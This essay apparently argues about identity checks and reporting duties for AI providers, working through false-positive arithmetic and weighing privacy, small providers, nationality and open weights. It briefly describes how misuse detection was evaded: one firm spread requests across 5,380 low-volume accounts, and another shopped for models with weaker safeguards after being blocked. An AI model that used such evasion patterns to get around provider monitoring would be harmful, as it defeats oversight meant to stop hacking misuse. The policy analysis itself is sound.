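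AI providers can often read a customer's request, whereas banks usually see an amount and a recipient and have to guess the purpose. AI providers can also stop the activity at once, which matters because a hacker may need only a few hours, and an American bank generally has 30 days to file a report. But someone Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model the same day, while someone who wants to move large sums has trouble avoiding banks. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so a report based on prompts can reveal much more than a bank statement.

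### A thousand bad accounts among ten million

Malicious users are rare, so even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 10 million foreign accounts and that 1,000 belong to malicious users. Its check catches 90 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

Malicious accounts flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

Innocent accounts flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

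Only 900 of the 100,890 flagged accounts are malicious, or about one in 112. The check also misses 100 malicious accounts.

If a reviewer spends half an hour on each flag, reviewing them all takes about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 28 people, which a frontier developer can afford. If the law instead makes the developer send every flag to the government, officials will get files on almost 100,000 innocent people and will have to review the flags themselves.

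Changing the design of the check makes a large difference:

| Design | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9 per cent |
| Check everyone, with a tenth as many false alarms | 900 | 9,999 | 8 per cent |
| Check everyone, then review each flag with the same accuracy | 810 | 1,000 | 45 per cent |
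| Check only the 100,000 heaviest users, if half the malicious accounts are among them | 450 | 995 | 31 per cent |

The third row is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. An honest security tester who looks suspicious to the software will often look suspicious to a person too. But a review helps far more than any likely improvement in the first check, and it misses only 90 of the 900 malicious accounts.

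A reporting duty should therefore apply only after a person has reviewed the account and found evidence of harmful conduct. A foreign address or an unusual volume of requests should only be a reason to start that review. Weaker evidence could be enough for very serious harms, since one true report about biological weapons may justify 50 false ones, which is not the case for spam.

The economist Előd Takáts showed in a model of bank reporting that heavy fines for missed cases lead banks to report almost everything, which makes the useful reports hard to find. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity to the US government carries the same risk. A safer rule would penalize a provider for lacking a serious review process, but not for reaching the wrong answer after an honest review.

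### Privacy and anonymous use

An identity check creates a record that links a person's name to their questions. That record could put an Iranian dissident, or a worker asking about a dangerous employer, at serious risk. U.S. law also protects anonymous speech. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

Developers try to limit the danger. Anthropic decides how its users' verification data may be used, but its *Identity verification* says an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users still feared their data would be stored and used for other purposes. They had some reason to worry about outside contractors, because in October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who attacked one of its suppliers might have obtained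 pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

Mistakes are also hard to challenge. OpenAI says it can't manually override a verification result or give further details of a decision. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a complaint on the company's forum, a developer in California describes sending a valid document and being refused without explanation, though a single complaint doesn't show how common this is.

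Supporters of checks can reply that few paying customers are anonymous, since they already give a payment card. Providers could also delete the identity document after checking it and keep only a note of the result. These are good answers for business accounts that want powerful tools, but they work less well for people using a free chatbot, where a check would end real anonymity and prevent little harm.

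### Small providers and lost trade

A start-up with three employees can't run a compliance department. If the law required every company that offers a model to identify its users, many small companies would leave the market or buy their models from a large cloud company that handles the checks. The banks' compliance costs support this objection. Supporters of the requirement would answer that a small provider can do as much damage as a large one if it offers the same model, and that hackers will look for the provider with the weakest checks. An exemption should therefore depend on what the model can do as well as the company's size.

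American developers could also lose customers to foreign rivals. A company in Jakarta that has to wait a week for approval can start using Chinese models such as Kimi or Qwen the same afternoon. Commenters gave the same warning about cloud companies in 2021, and the case has become stronger since. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese open-source models already handle most of the world's AI work, although that claim must depend heavily on how one counts the work.

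The resale market is a partial answer, since many Chinese programmers go to some trouble to use Claude when they could use a Chinese model legally. But they pay a tenth of the price, so their choice is weak evidence of what a full-price customer would tolerate. A ten-minute check will probably drive away few businesses, while a ban based on who owns the customer, like Anthropic's, is certain to lose the customers it covers.

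### Nationality

Checks aimed at foreigners can easily become checks on particular nationalities. The June order treated a Canadian in Chicago as a risk because of their passport. If a provider flags people partly because they are Chinese or Iranian, the innocent people among the 99,990 will mostly come from those countries.

Officials can reply that nationality is useful information because some governments direct their citizens and companies to collect technology. That argument supports checking a company's owners more than it supports checking a person's citizenship. Anthropic's ownership bar does not apply to a Chinese engineer who works for a German firm in Berlin. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries it supports, but it accepts residence permits, so the same engineer could use a German one. Ownership rules still hurt the employees of a harmless Chinese-owned company,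 who had no say in its ownership.

### Narrower duties

One proposal is to check only customers above a certain level of use. This suits rented computing, but it works badly for API access if the provider counts each account separately. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 860 exchanges a day per account, which might have stood out. But Moonshot relayed its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts, which averaged only about six a day each, fewer than many office workers send. A usage threshold would have to apply to groups of accounts that appear to belong together, and finding those groups takes the same monitoring that developers already do.

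Another approach is to put the duty on business customers that resell access. They would have to declare that they resell, keep records of their own customers and answer questions about them. Honest resellers could do this fairly easily, and although the resellers in Haidian would not comply, a provider could close an undeclared resale account simply because it was undeclared, without having to prove what anyone used it for.

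Vetting customers according to the capabilities they want to use looks more promising. Anyone could use a model for ordinary writing and programming, but a customer who wanted help with advanced hacking or biology would have to show who they were and where they worked. Anthropic has concluded that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. This approach would also spare small providers from vetting customers if their models can't do anything especially dangerous.

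Such a rule would need to cover all the leading developers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American laboratory's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

### Once the weights are public

None of these duties covers people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Vetting customers before giving them advanced hacking help will become less effective as more open-weight models gain the hacking skills that Zhipu's newest one already has.

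Most people don't run large models themselves. A model with more than a trillion parameters needs expensive machines, so many users rent access from a hosting company, which could check its customers whether or not the weights are public. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, which identifies those customers to the developer. A well-funded intelligence service can buy its own machines and ignore the licence, but a small criminal group is more likely to rent, and a check by the hosting company could still hinder it.
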